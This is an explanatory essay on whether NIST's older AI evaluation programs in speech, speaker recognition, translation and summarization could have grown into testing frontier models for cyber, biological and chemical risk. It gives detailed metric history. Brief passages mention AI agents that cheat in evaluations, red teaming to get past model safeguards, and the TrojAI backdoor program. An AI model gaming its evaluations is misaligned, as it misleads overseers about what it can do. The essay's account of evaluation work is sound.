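# Could NIST's Pre-2023 AI Measurement Programs Have Grown into Frontier Model Testing?

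## NIST, frontier model testing and the counterfactual question

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, maintains the country's measurement standards. Since the late 1960s it has also measured how well computers do tasks that once needed a person, such as matching fingerprints, transcribing speech, searching documents and recognizing faces. In late 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The institute drew part of its staff from AI safety organizations and AI companies. NIST already employed people with decades of experience testing AI, which raises the question of whether its own programs could have grown into frontier model testing without the newcomers.

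### Why a measurement agency tests AI

Congress founded NIST in 1901 to fix what NIST (2009) calls "a second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. NIST was to be a public laboratory whose measurements buyers and sellers could both trust. In later testimony it described itself as a "non-regulatory agency" and "an experienced partner of industry". It does not license AI products, and it cannot order a company to submit one for testing or keep one off the market.

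This work suits AI because developers are poor judges of their own products. A company that reports its own speech recognizer's error rate chooses the recordings, the speakers and the way errors are counted, so nobody can compare its figure with a rival's. A laboratory with nothing to sell can give every system the same test. A National Academies panel credited NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with a "combination of expertise and neutrality" that helps industry, citing its speech recognition contests as an example.

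Such a contest is called a shared-task evaluation. The organizers define a task, collect data for it and settle the ground truth, meaning the right answer for each item. They also choose a metric. *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a planning paper by NIST's testing staff, loosely defines a metric as a function from a system's possible outputs to numbers. Teams from companies and universities run their systems on the same inputs and send back the outputs. The organizers score everything the same way, publish the results and often hold a workshop where the teams compare methods. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a contest for search systems, has worked this way for decades, and NIST counts the 2025 round as the thirty-fourth. In a newer variant, developers provide their models for testing instead of running them on the data themselves. The Artificial Intelligence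 Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) announced in July, lets developers volunteer models for testing on sequestered data, which they never see and so cannot train on.

According to the planning paper, NIST had run "hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems" by 2021. Most of them measured accuracy or robustness (how well accuracy holds up when the data are noisy or come from a new source). The staff wanted to evaluate other properties too, including safety. In a short paragraph on safety, they proposed looking at formal methods (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) and at practice in healthcare and insurance. The paragraph does not mention dangerous abilities in general-purpose models, which is unsurprising because the paper was written well over a year before ChatGPT was released.

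Congress had by then given the work an explicit legal basis. A provision that took effect in January 2021, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, allows NIST's director to support "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks" for accuracy and safety assurance, and research on whether AI systems withstand adversarial attacks. It also gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In August 2022 Congress added a power to set up testbeds that examine how AI systems fail, malfunction or come under attack. The section does not mention biological weapons or require companies to cooperate. Still, it gave a director who wanted to start testing frontier models in early 2023 a legal basis for doing so. If something held NIST back, it was more likely a lack of skills, money or access.

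### The old division and the new institute

The testing staff worked in the Information Technology Laboratory, mostly in its Information Access Division. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory Divisions* describes the other divisions as covering cybersecurity, software and statistics. The Statistical Engineering Division dates from 1946, so advice on experimental design and error bars was available in the same laboratory.

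The Information Access Division appears to have become the Technology Test and Evaluation Division in 2026. The old division's entry and the newer page, NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation Division*, have the same mission statement, word for word. They also have the same chief, Mark Przybocki, who joined in 1993 to help run speech recognition tests and rose to head the Information Access Division, according to NIST's *Mark A. Przybocki*. NIST (2026) still gave him that title in a March briefing for its outside advisers, while NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation Division Staff* lists him as chief under the new name. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division announced the blind-data tests in July, so the change probably happened between the end of March and the end of July.

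NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance Congress had requested, in January 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute followed late that year. The institute has since been renamed twice. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) still used that name in July 2026. By 12 October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) used the current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described the older name as in use "until recently".

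The new name follows a change of vocabulary across the government. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that federal agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". One odd result is that NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* traces the agency's "SI" testing back to the fingerprint matchers of the late 1960s. The term does not indicate how capable a system is.

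The old division remained separate from the institute. In the March 2026 briefing, CAISI was responsible for American and foreign frontier models and for tests related to national security, while the Information Technology Laboratory ran its own programs on generative AI and on the effects of AI in use. Two groups within NIST have therefore been testing modern AI for nearly three years, with different staff and assignments.

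### What a frontier model evaluation involves

Frontier model evaluation means testing the most capable general-purpose models, especially for abilities that could cause serious harm. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the center should focus on.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network. The tester builds a small imitation network on isolated machines, leaves a security flaw in one of them and hides a random string of characters behind it. Agent software connects the model to a command line. The model writes commands, and the software runs each one and returns the result, until the model submits the string or reaches its step limit. The tester repeats the exercise many times on networks of varying difficulty. Government testers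 assess models for this kind of ability. NIST lists among its recent work a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber capabilities by CAISI and its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

If the model returns the string without cheating, it can do the task. If it fails, the tester learns much less, because the model may lack the skill, the instructions may have been poor, the agent software may have cut off long outputs, or the model may have refused as its developer trained it to. This ambiguity is the biggest difference between frontier testing and a shared task. A team that enters a speech recognition contest wants a high score and spends months tuning its system to get one, so NIST only has to score the result. A company whose model might help a hacker gains nothing from a high score, so the tester has to do the tuning.

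A second difference is that the 2021 planning paper starts from applications. It expresses doubt that any single evaluation could cover all of AI, and sets out a plan to pick the uses where measurement was most needed. That made sense for face recognition, but a frontier model has no single application, and the ability that matters most may be one that nobody designed it to have.

### Eight capacities

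An organization that tests frontier models needs to be able to do eight things.

1. Define a task with ground truth. In the break-in test the hidden string does the job. In biology it is harder, since nobody can let a model help make a real pathogen and see what happens, and the tester needs a harmless stand-in with known answers. The tester also has to check that the model earned its score. CAISI staff have published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

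2. Judge open-ended output. A frontier model writes plans, programs and long explanations, and two good answers may share hardly a sentence. Someone has to write grading rules, find graders who know the subject and measure how often they agree. If another AI model does the grading, someone has to check that model too.

3. Keep test data secret. Developers train their models on much of the public internet, so a published question may already be in the training data. Frontier models add a difficulty that older contests could avoid: when a model runs only on its developer's computers, the tester must send the questions there, and secrecy then depends on an agreement with the company.

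4. State uncertainty. Ten failures in ten attempts sounds conclusive, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power is 0.056). The choice of tasks adds its own uncertainty, because a dozen imitation networks are only a small sample of the real ones.

5. Get access to companies' systems. The public version of a model refuses many requests and sits behind filters. According to the March 2026 briefing, CAISI's agreements give it "privileged access to models pre and post deployment", and waive the terms of service so that its testers may try to defeat the safeguards. A non-regulatory agency has to obtain all this by persuasion.

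6. Draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. The means are better prompts, tools, agent software and sometimes further training. Elicitation overlaps with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, because a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do.

7. Bring in expertise in weapons and cyberattack, with security clearances. A chemist has to say whether a model's advice would help someone who is trying to make a nerve agent or merely repeats a textbook. Some of the facts needed for that judgment are classified.

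8. Work in weeks. TREC runs on a yearly cycle. Developers release new models every few months, and a finding that arrives after the next model is out has lost most of its use. The March briefing lists "rapid-fire" evaluation of Chinese models as a line of work in its own right.

A measurement laboratory would probably be good at ground truth, grading, secrecy and error bars, but it has no special reason to be good at elicitation or to know about nerve agents. Strength in one of these areas does little to make up for weakness in another. If a model is badly prompted, for example, even a careful confidence interval around its score won't show what the model can do.

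### What "without outside recruits" could mean

The counterfactual question is whether NIST's Information Technology Laboratory could have tested new frontier models around the time of their release and given the government defensible findings on their cyber, biological and chemical risks. This assumes that the Commerce Department had assigned the laboratory the job in late 2023, when the department set up the institute, and leaves aside whether anyone would have asked. The answer still depends on whose help the laboratory could get.

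On the strictest reading, NIST could call only on the employees and associates already in its established divisions, though they would be free to change subject and learn new skills. The record before 2023 shows some signs of such flexibility. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Selected Divisions of the Information Technology Laboratory* (2021) praised the TREC group for "well-chosen new evaluation foci", such as health misinformation and fair ranking, though both were still search problems. In October 2023 Elham Tabassi, the laboratory official who led NIST's AI program, told a House committee about work on new evaluations. Washington Technology's *NIST plans new risk evaluation methods and standards tracking for AI* (2023) reported that these were meant to identify potential harms from AI systems before deployment. So existing staff were moving toward pre-deployment testing on their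 own initiative, at least in their plans.

The programs the same people built after 2023 are also useful evidence, because they show which methods the staff chose when they had generative models to work with and were fairly free to decide their approach. The old division's lack of cyberattack tests is weak evidence that it could not have built them, since it had little reason to do so once the institute was assigned frontier model testing.

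A looser reading adds ordinary hiring. NIST would have filled posts through its usual channels with statisticians, software engineers and new graduates in machine learning. Congress had already asked for such growth in *42 U.S.C. § 18937*, which directs NIST to expand its "scientific staff and research infrastructure" for AI. The line between an ordinary hire and an outside recruit is blurry, but a graduate who learns elicitation on the job at NIST would be an ordinary hire, while someone who had already designed dangerous-capability tests at an AI company or a safety organization would be an outside recruit. The relevant evidence is what NIST could pay, how fast it could hire, how much money it had and whether people with the right training applied. At the end of the March 2026 briefing, NIST asked its advisers how to "accelerate partnerships and recruitment of talented AI researchers".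 This suggests that recruitment was still a concern more than two years after the institute's founding, though the question covered the whole agency and not just the old division.

Under the most generous reading, other agencies could also lend their experts. One working example is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which CAISI chairs. Its members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the former Defense Department). These experts could supply the weapons knowledge and the clearances. It is much less clear that they could handle elicitation, since a biologist with a clearance may never have built agent software.

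TRAINS shows that security agencies will work with a body inside NIST. But that body had outside recruits on its staff, and the agencies may have joined partly because of them. The old division's earlier work with intelligence agencies is a better guide to what it could have arranged. Before 2023, the division's staff were building test data and running the leaderboard for TrojAI, a program on hidden backdoors in AI models. They did this as part of a team under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the US intelligence community.

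## Speech recognition and speaker tests since the 1980s

The old division's work for defense and intelligence sponsors goes back at least to the 1980s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, wanted a neutral party to check whether its speech researchers were making progress and turned to NIST.

Speech recognition had a poor reputation with funders at the time. In 1969 John Pierce, a vice president at Bell Labs, had published a scathing letter complaining that speech researchers built elaborate programs that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody gained reliable knowledge. The linguist Mark Liberman blames Pierce's attacks for the fact that the US funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

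Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, ended the drought by organizing the research around shared-task evaluations, with NIST as the scorer. In a 2011 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), Liberman wrote that the method "began as an attempt to ensure against fraud" and then proved very good at helping researchers share ideas. Some researchers resented it at first and said it was like being back in first grade. But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, because they could see right away whether a change had helped.

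### One round, from plan to workshop

According to NIST's *Speaker Recognition*, a round of testing starts when NIST publishes an evaluation plan with the tasks and rules. The rules can be strict. For a test of programs that recognize people by their voices, *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) told teams to judge each pair of recordings separately and not to let anyone listen to the data.

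NIST also distributes recordings with the right answers attached, so that teams can train and tune their systems. According to *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*, the magnetic tapes it first sent them on were often unreadable, and the staff tried video cassettes and digital audio tape before moving to CD-ROMs.

The teams then receive new recordings without answers, run their systems on them and send NIST the output. In March 2000, five teams from AT&T, BBN, SRI, Cambridge University and Mississippi State University transcribed English telephone conversations containing 42,993 words. NIST (2000) published the first scores on 5 April. The release later included the correct transcripts and the scoring software, so anyone could check the scores. BBN's system turned out to have a bug, and AT&T's had adapted incorrectly to one conversation. NIST accepted corrected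 runs from both companies and posted them beside the faulty ones, which it labeled "bug".

The staff also had to determine which differences between systems' scores were real and which resulted from the choice of conversations. Every system had transcribed the same utterances, so the staff could compare two systems utterance by utterance. A mumbled sentence would add errors for both systems and have little effect on the difference in their scores. NIST published statistical comparisons of this kind with the scores.

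The round ends with a workshop, where NIST presents the official results and the teams explain their methods. Attendance can be a condition of entry. NIST (2024) required teams in that year's speaker test to send someone to the December workshop in San Juan.

### Counting wrong words

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate. Software lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

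word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

If a speaker says "do not send the new budget to my office today" and the system writes "do send the new budget to my old office Tuesday", the system has dropped "not", added "old" and replaced "today" with "Tuesday". That makes three errors in ten spoken words, or 30%. The error rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough extra words. All words are weighted equally, so dropping "not", which reverses the instruction, counts the same as dropping "the".

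In the March 2000 test, Cambridge's was the best single system, with an error rate of 25.4% (15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions). Mississippi State's system had an error rate of 49.1%.

Scoring a transcript requires rules about what counts as correct. People spell "uh-huh" in several ways, so NIST kept a list of equivalent spellings, and its software treated every hesitation sound as the same word. This was competent work on the first of the eight capacities, defining a task with ground truth. But ground truth is about as easy to define for transcription as for any task, because two people who listen to a clear recording will write down nearly the same words. A translated sentence has many correct versions, and NIST needed other methods to score translations. A list of spellings would not cover a frontier model's open-ended answers either.

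### Harder tasks as scores improved

The early DARPA tests were narrow. Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, describes several years of work on two sets of recordings, Resource Management and the Air Travel Information System, followed by a plan for a much larger set based on the *Wall Street Journal*. A chart in NIST's *Speech to Text* shows how the tests expanded from 1988 to 2003. The vocabularies in the read speech tests grew from 1,000 words to 5,000 and then 20,000, and NIST added spontaneous speech, noise, varied microphones, news broadcasts and conversation.

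*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest word error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. The 1998 round also included a contest for systems that transcribed a recording in less than ten times its length. The best of these had an error rate of 16.1%, which put them about a year behind the best systems without a time limit.

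The error rate of 25.4% on telephone calls two years later reflects a harder task rather than a decline in speech recognition, since people on the phone interrupt each other and trail off, which newsreaders mostly don't do. But when the task changes, scores alone don't show whether the test is harder or the systems are weaker. Running an old system on the new test partly solves this problem. In 2000 the company Dragon did this with the system it had entered in 1998, and got an error rate of 30.0%, only slightly worse than most of the newer entries.

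NIST's separate news test ended in 1999. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, one series combined news, telephone calls and meetings from 2002, and meetings became its main focus from 2005. The meetings had several speakers and microphones at varying distances, and systems had to identify who spoke when as well as what they said. NIST's *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations* followed that series, starting with a pilot in 2017, and used some of the most difficult acoustic conditions.

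Frontier testers also need to retire each test before it stops separating good systems from better ones. NIST's staff had plenty of practice at this, but they usually knew what to test next because their sponsors wanted to process phone calls and foreign broadcasts. Choosing the next test is harder when the concern is an ability that nobody has seen yet.

### Misses and false alarms

In 1996 NIST began a second long series of tests, on recognizing who is speaking. In each trial, the system gets a sample of a known person's voice and a second recording, and has to decide whether that person is speaking in the second recording. The first test had ten systems and 4,000 trials, and recent ones typically have hundreds of systems and millions of trials (Greenberg, 2024, *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*).

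A speaker recognition system scores each pair of recordings and accepts the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. It can miss a true match or raise a false alarm by accepting a stranger. Gonzalez-Rodriguez explains in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* that the scores of true matches and strangers overlap, so no threshold eliminates both errors. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Researchers often summarize a system's performance by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss and false alarm rates are equal.

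The best threshold depends on the use. A company that recognizes customers by voice may not want to annoy them with rejections, while an analyst searching a million calls for one person would drown in false alarms. NIST therefore ranks systems by a weighted cost:

cost = (cost of a miss × share of true matches × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × share of strangers × false alarm rate)

The "share" describes a hypothetical use and doesn't have to match the test data. NIST then divides the result by the cost of a trivial strategy, such as always answering no, so a score of 1 means the system does no better than that strategy.

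For years NIST's speaker tests set the penalty for a miss at 10, the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and the assumed share of true matches at 1%. The main 2010 test cut the penalty for a miss to 1 and the share of true matches to 0.1%, which made false alarms count about 100 times as heavily relative to misses. Under the old settings, where lower scores are better, a system that misses 10% of matches and raises false alarms on 1% of non-matches would score 0.20, beating the 0.40 of a more cautious system that misses 40% but raises false alarms on only 0.01%. Under the new settings, the first system would score 10.1, about ten times worse than a system that rejected every speaker, while the cautious one would score 0.50.

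The entrants adjusted, and *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011) found that many systems had fewer false alarms that year. Teams also had to set their thresholds before seeing the answers, so a badly chosen threshold could give a poor score to a system that separated voices well. The same trade-off comes up in NIST's later tests of programs that detect AI-written text.

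Very low false alarm rates are difficult to measure because the errors are rare. Martin and Greenberg used a "rule of 30", under which a tester should see about thirty errors before trusting an error rate. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, that requires 30,000 trials with strangers. If thirty errors are expected, chance will usually move the count by up to nine either way (1.645 times the square root of 30, for a 90% range), or 30%. When teams asked for more trials, NIST provided an extended version of the test with about 300,000 stranger trials per condition where it could.

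By this rule, a tester needs 3,000 attempts to measure how often a model breaks into a network if it succeeds once in 100 attempts. That may be too expensive when each attempt is a long agent run. Extra trials also add less information when they share the same material. The main new collection in 2010 had 430 speakers, and comparisons involving the same voice are not independent, nor are repeated attacks on the same simulated network. Still, people who had planned tests this way for years were well prepared for the fourth capacity, stating uncertainty. Craig Greenberg, who presented the 2010 results with Alvin Martin, was still publishing on NIST's speaker tests in 2026, so at least some of that experience was at NIST when the AI Safety Institute was created.

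*Two decades into speaker recognition evaluation* calls the steady move to harder conditions a hallmark of the series. Gonzalez-Rodriguez gives examples of what such changes did to equal error rates:

| Change in the test | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Test speech cut from 30 seconds to 3 | 6% | 15% |
| Test speech from other microphones instead of the telephone | 2% | 4% to 8% |
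| Speaker switches language between recordings | 3% | 8% |

NIST added background noise to its speaker tests in 2012 and included an audio-visual test in the 2019 round. The 2024 round had shorter test recordings, some with several people in them (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, 2025). This audio remains difficult. One research system had an equal error rate of 11.7% on it (*Xi+*, 2025).

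### Work that the entrants did for NIST

NIST never needed access to the systems, because the teams ran them on their own computers. In 2008 it stated that it had not independently evaluated the systems and that nobody should treat the results as a product test. That caution was sensible, since Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) note in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that even systems with impressive benchmark results struggle to generalize to other uses. Frontier testers have to generalize in this way when they draw conclusions about real networks from a score on a simulated one.

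Running the test this way also limited secrecy. The recordings were new and NIST hid the answers, but every team received a copy of the recordings, and NIST relied on the teams to obey the rule against listening to them. In 2010, NIST withheld the answers to one set of recordings, on how voices change with age, even after the test so that it could reuse the set. This was a modest version of the third capacity, keeping test data secret.

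The entrants did nearly all the elicitation too. Gonzalez-Rodriguez complains that they joined in large groups and merged as many as tens of systems to get better scores, producing entries that nobody would use in practice. BBN also corrected its own bug in 2000, help that a frontier tester can't count on from developers. NIST did a little merging itself, combining the teams' telephone transcripts into one that was slightly better than any of them, at 25.1%. That took good engineering but didn't involve probing an unfamiliar system.

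The teams had good reasons to cooperate. DARPA was paying many of them, and others joined at their own expense for the data and the workshop. The 2010 speaker test attracted 58 sites on five continents, including universities in China and a company in Russia. Getting so many groups to accept one set of rules takes some skill, but because NIST was offering them something they wanted, the experience did little to prepare it for the fifth capacity, getting access to companies' systems.

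NIST's speed is harder to judge, because it could score a test quickly but took much longer to make a new one. The March 2000 test shows how fast scoring could be, and by 2014 an online system gave teams an estimate of their score as soon as they submitted. A similar contest in 2019 drew 1,347 submissions from 67 organizations, according to NIST. New tests took longer because someone had to collect and label fresh speech. NIST ran two rounds of the transcription series a year in 2003 and 2004, with different tasks in each, while the speaker tests settled into a round every two years or so. Singer, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, were still analyzing the 2024 results two years later. The sponsors' research programs ran for years, so NIST staff had little reason to learn how to build a new test in a few weeks.

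## Machine translation and summarization tests

From 2001, NIST also tested machine translation and summarization. Unlike transcription, these tasks have too many acceptable outputs for an answer key to list. The tests were the closest NIST came before 2023 to grading a frontier model's writing, the second of the eight capacities.

### The open translation evaluations

DARPA began the translation tests in 2001 under TIDES, a program on foreign-language text. According to NIST's *Open Machine Translation Evaluation* (2010), the aim was to produce translations that were both adequate (faithful to the original's meaning) and fluent. The series lasted until 2015.

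In the 2005 round, 20 groups translated into English from a set of 100 Arabic and 100 Chinese news articles. Translation agencies supplied four independent English versions of each article as references. NIST (2005) let the teams train only on data from before December 2004 and took all the test articles from that month or later, so they could not be in the training data. The same precaution works for a language model if its developer discloses when the training data end.

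Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn describe how people judged the results in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. English speakers first saw only the system's translation of a sentence and rated its fluency from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (flawless). They then saw a reference translation and rated adequacy, or how much of the reference's meaning the system had conveyed, also from 1 to 5. Two judges scored every sentence without looking at the Arabic or Chinese. A 1994 DARPA evaluation had come closer to measuring usefulness, because assessors had to answer questions about a document after reading its translation.

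### How BLEU works

Human judging was too slow for teams that changed their systems every day. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001), in *Bleu*, complained that it could take months, and proposed a score that a computer could calculate in seconds. They worked at IBM, and the name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy". The score depends on how many short word sequences a translation shares with the references:

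BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of the translation's words that also appear in a reference, p2 is the share of its word pairs, and p3 and p4 are the shares of its three-word and four-word sequences. The counts are "clipped", so a word counts only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. If a translation is just "the" repeated seven times and the reference contains "the" twice, clipping lowers p1 from 1 to 2/7. The brevity penalty keeps a system from scoring well by writing only the few words most likely to be right. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the reference's length and c is the translation's.

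Suppose the reference is "the guards closed the bridge before the storm arrived" and a system writes "the guards closed the bridge before a storm". Seven of the output's eight words match, as do five of its seven word pairs, four of its six three-word sequences and three of its five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so the penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88. Multiplying 0.71 by 0.88 gives a score of 0.62.

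"The guards shut the bridge before the storm came" means the same as the reference but scores 0.51, lower than the 0.66 for "The guards opened the bridge before the storm arrived," which means the opposite. In practice, BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set and uses several references, so many such errors average out. The number of references also affects the score. Papineni and colleagues found that the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two, so a BLEU score means little outside its own test.

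DARPA asked NIST to build a tool based on IBM's idea. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002) describes NIST's variant. IBM's formula multiplies the four shares, so a shortage of long matches can drag the whole score down. NIST instead added the counts, for sequences of up to five words. It gave rare sequences more weight, partly because a system could otherwise raise its score with common phrases such as "of the". It also reduced the penalty for translations that were only slightly short.

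The new score was more stable than BLEU when the test documents changed, and it tracked human ratings of adequacy better on all four collections of translations that Doddington tried. It tracked ratings of fluency better on only one of the four. The official results for 2005 still used BLEU.

### Where BLEU agreed with human judges

Doddington compared BLEU, an automatic score, with human ratings of the same systems. For machine translations, the correlation was above 0.9 in every comparison except fluency in translations from Japanese, perhaps because those systems were all about equally good. BLEU scored professional translators well above the machines, but the correlation was much lower for them, and BLEU ranked them poorly against one another. Doddington suggested that the differences between them were too subtle to detect by counting word sequences. A tester who validates an automatic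 grader on weak AI models could run into the same problem when stronger ones arrive.

In the 2005 Arabic test, the entry that human judges rated highest came only sixth by BLEU. Linear B, a British company, had produced it by having English speakers choose among the machine's alternative phrases and edit the result. One of its sentences said that an Iranian official "will not attend" a conference, where a reference translation had "would boycott". The judges gave that sentence 4s and 5s. They gave 2s and 3s to a rival system's garbled version, which left out the boycott but had about as many matching word sequences. Across seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings, but 87% when Linear B was excluded.

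NIST had listed Linear B separately because people had helped with its translations and had used a search engine, which gave them access to material from after the cut-off date. So the case is weak evidence about comparisons between fully automatic systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with Systran, a commercial translator that used rules instead of learning from translated texts. They trained a statistical system on 1/64 of a collection of French and English parliamentary proceedings, and its BLEU score was slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that Systran's BLEU score had vastly understated its quality.

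Systran had also entered the main Arabic contest in 2005 and come seventh of nine, with a BLEU score of 0.11 to Google's 0.51. Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted human ratings for seven entries, but Systran's was not among them, so those ratings don't show how much of the gap reflected a difference in translation quality.

Developers had tuned most of the statistical systems in that plot to get high BLEU scores, which gave those systems an extra advantage. NIST's *MetricsMATR* (2008) warned that such optimizations "fail in the same respects that the metrics fail". An AI developer who trains a model against an automatic grader faces the same risk.

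### A contest for metrics

NIST responded to these problems with MetricsMATR, a contest for the metrics themselves. Teams entered scoring programs instead of translation systems, and NIST ran the programs on translations that people had already judged. The 2008 round compared 39 metrics, including seven older ones. NIST did not release the test set, which protected the data better than in the speech tests, where every team received a copy of the recordings.

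The human judgments were also more varied than before. At least two judges rated how much of the meaning each translation conveyed, from 1 to 7, and then said whether it meant essentially the same as the reference. For other data, judges chose between two systems' translations of a sentence, or an annotator corrected a translation with as few edits as possible so that NIST could count the changes. Comparing a metric with several kinds of judgment helps show whether it tracks quality in general or only one measure of it.

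NIST's *Metrics for Machine Translation Evaluation* gives the best correlations with the 7-point ratings. These are the figures for metrics that had one reference translation to work with:

| Best metric | Single sentences | Documents | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available before the contest | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| New in 2008 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| New in 2010 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

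Two rounds of competition hardly improved the scoring of single sentences. The figures are also somewhat inflated, since each comes from whichever of many metrics happened to do best in that column. The metrics ranked systems much better than they graded sentences because errors on individual sentences partly cancel out in an average.

### Summaries and the pyramid method

Summaries are harder to score than translations because people disagree about what to include as well as how to word it. NIST tested summarization systems at its Document Understanding Conference from 2001 to 2007, then moved the tests to a new Text Analysis Conference in 2008.

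*Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007* (Dang, 2007) describes a summarization test with 45 topics and 25 news articles on each. One topic was which countries had signed the treaty banning land mines, which had refused and why, and how effective the treaty had been. Systems had to answer in 250 words, and four of NIST's ten assessors also wrote summaries for each topic. When assessors rated the content of all the summaries from 1 to 5, the lowest-rated person averaged 4.5 and the best system 3.4. *DUC in context*, which covers the rounds up to 2006, reports that systems seldom beat simple baselines based on how newspapers structure their articles.

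The pyramid method, described by Owczarzak and Dang (2009) in *Evaluation of automatic summaries*, measures content more carefully. An assessor breaks the human summaries into short statements of fact. Each fact's weight is the number of human summaries that include it. The assessor then looks for these facts in the system's summary, adds up their weights and divides by the highest total that a summary of average length could reach.

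Suppose four people's summaries contain five facts on average, and the five most popular facts have weights of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The highest total is 16. A system that includes facts with weights of 4, 2 and 1 scores 7/16, or 0.44. The system's wording doesn't matter, because a person decides whether each fact is there. Testers could grade a frontier model's long answers with a similar checklist written by experts. But a system gets no credit for a fact that none of the experts included, and in frontier testing that could be the most important one.

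ROUGE is a faster, automatic measure. It measures how much of the references appears in the system's text, whereas BLEU measures the reverse. One version, ROUGE-2, counts word pairs. In 2007 its correlation with the assessors' content ratings was 0.88 across the automatic systems. But the system with the highest ROUGE-2 score came only 13th of 32 in the assessors' ratings, although the difference between its rating and the top one could have been due to chance.

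Owczarzak and Dang also studied how much test material such comparisons need. With all 48 topics of a 2008 test, the correlation with overall human ratings was 0.83 for ROUGE-2 and 0.90 for the pyramid method. With one topic, both fell to between 0.42 and 0.43. The number of reference summaries mattered much less, and ROUGE-2 still reached 0.80 with one reference per topic instead of four. Human ratings also needed many topics to be reliable. Rankings based on one topic had a correlation of only 0.18 with rankings based on another, compared with 0.85 for two sets of 24 topics. This suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should usually pay for more tasks before more reference answers.

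ROUGE had weaknesses similar to BLEU's. *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) found that it correlated strongly with human ratings but missed much of the gap in quality between human and machine summaries. *The ICSI Summarization System at TAC 2008* (Gillick, Favre and Hakkani-Tür, 2008) describes an entry that shortened sentences to fit more in. It got high ROUGE scores, but people rated it lower than the team's simpler entry. NIST kept paying for human ratings, though it couldn't afford them for every entry. Assessors judged 57 of the 71 submissions in 2008, according to Dang and Owczarzak's *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task*.

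### Marines with speech translators

A high score in these contests did not show that people could use the output. NIST came closer to testing this in TRANSTAC, a DARPA program that ran from 2006 to 2010 and developed devices to translate speech between American troops and local civilians. *Performance Evaluation of Speech Translation Systems* (Weiss, Schlenoff and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of five laptop systems in July 2007. Ten Marine reservists who had served in Iraq and ten Iraqi Arabic speakers acted out scenes such as a vehicle checkpoint, some of them outdoors with the laptop in a backpack.

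Each Marine had a list of questions to ask, and NIST counted how many answers reached the Marine in ten minutes. If the Iraqi speaker said "the house down the road from the mosque" and the Marine learned only that it was a house down the road, the strict score was 0 and the loose score was 0.5.

The staff took care to ensure that people relied on the machine for answers. Nearly all the Iraqi Arabic speakers they could recruit in the United States knew some English and might have responded to the Marine's English instead of the machine's translation, so in the lab they wore headphones that played white noise whenever someone spoke English. The Marines also had to report each answer to an evaluator, who could notice if a Marine gave an answer remembered from an earlier session that the machine had not produced.

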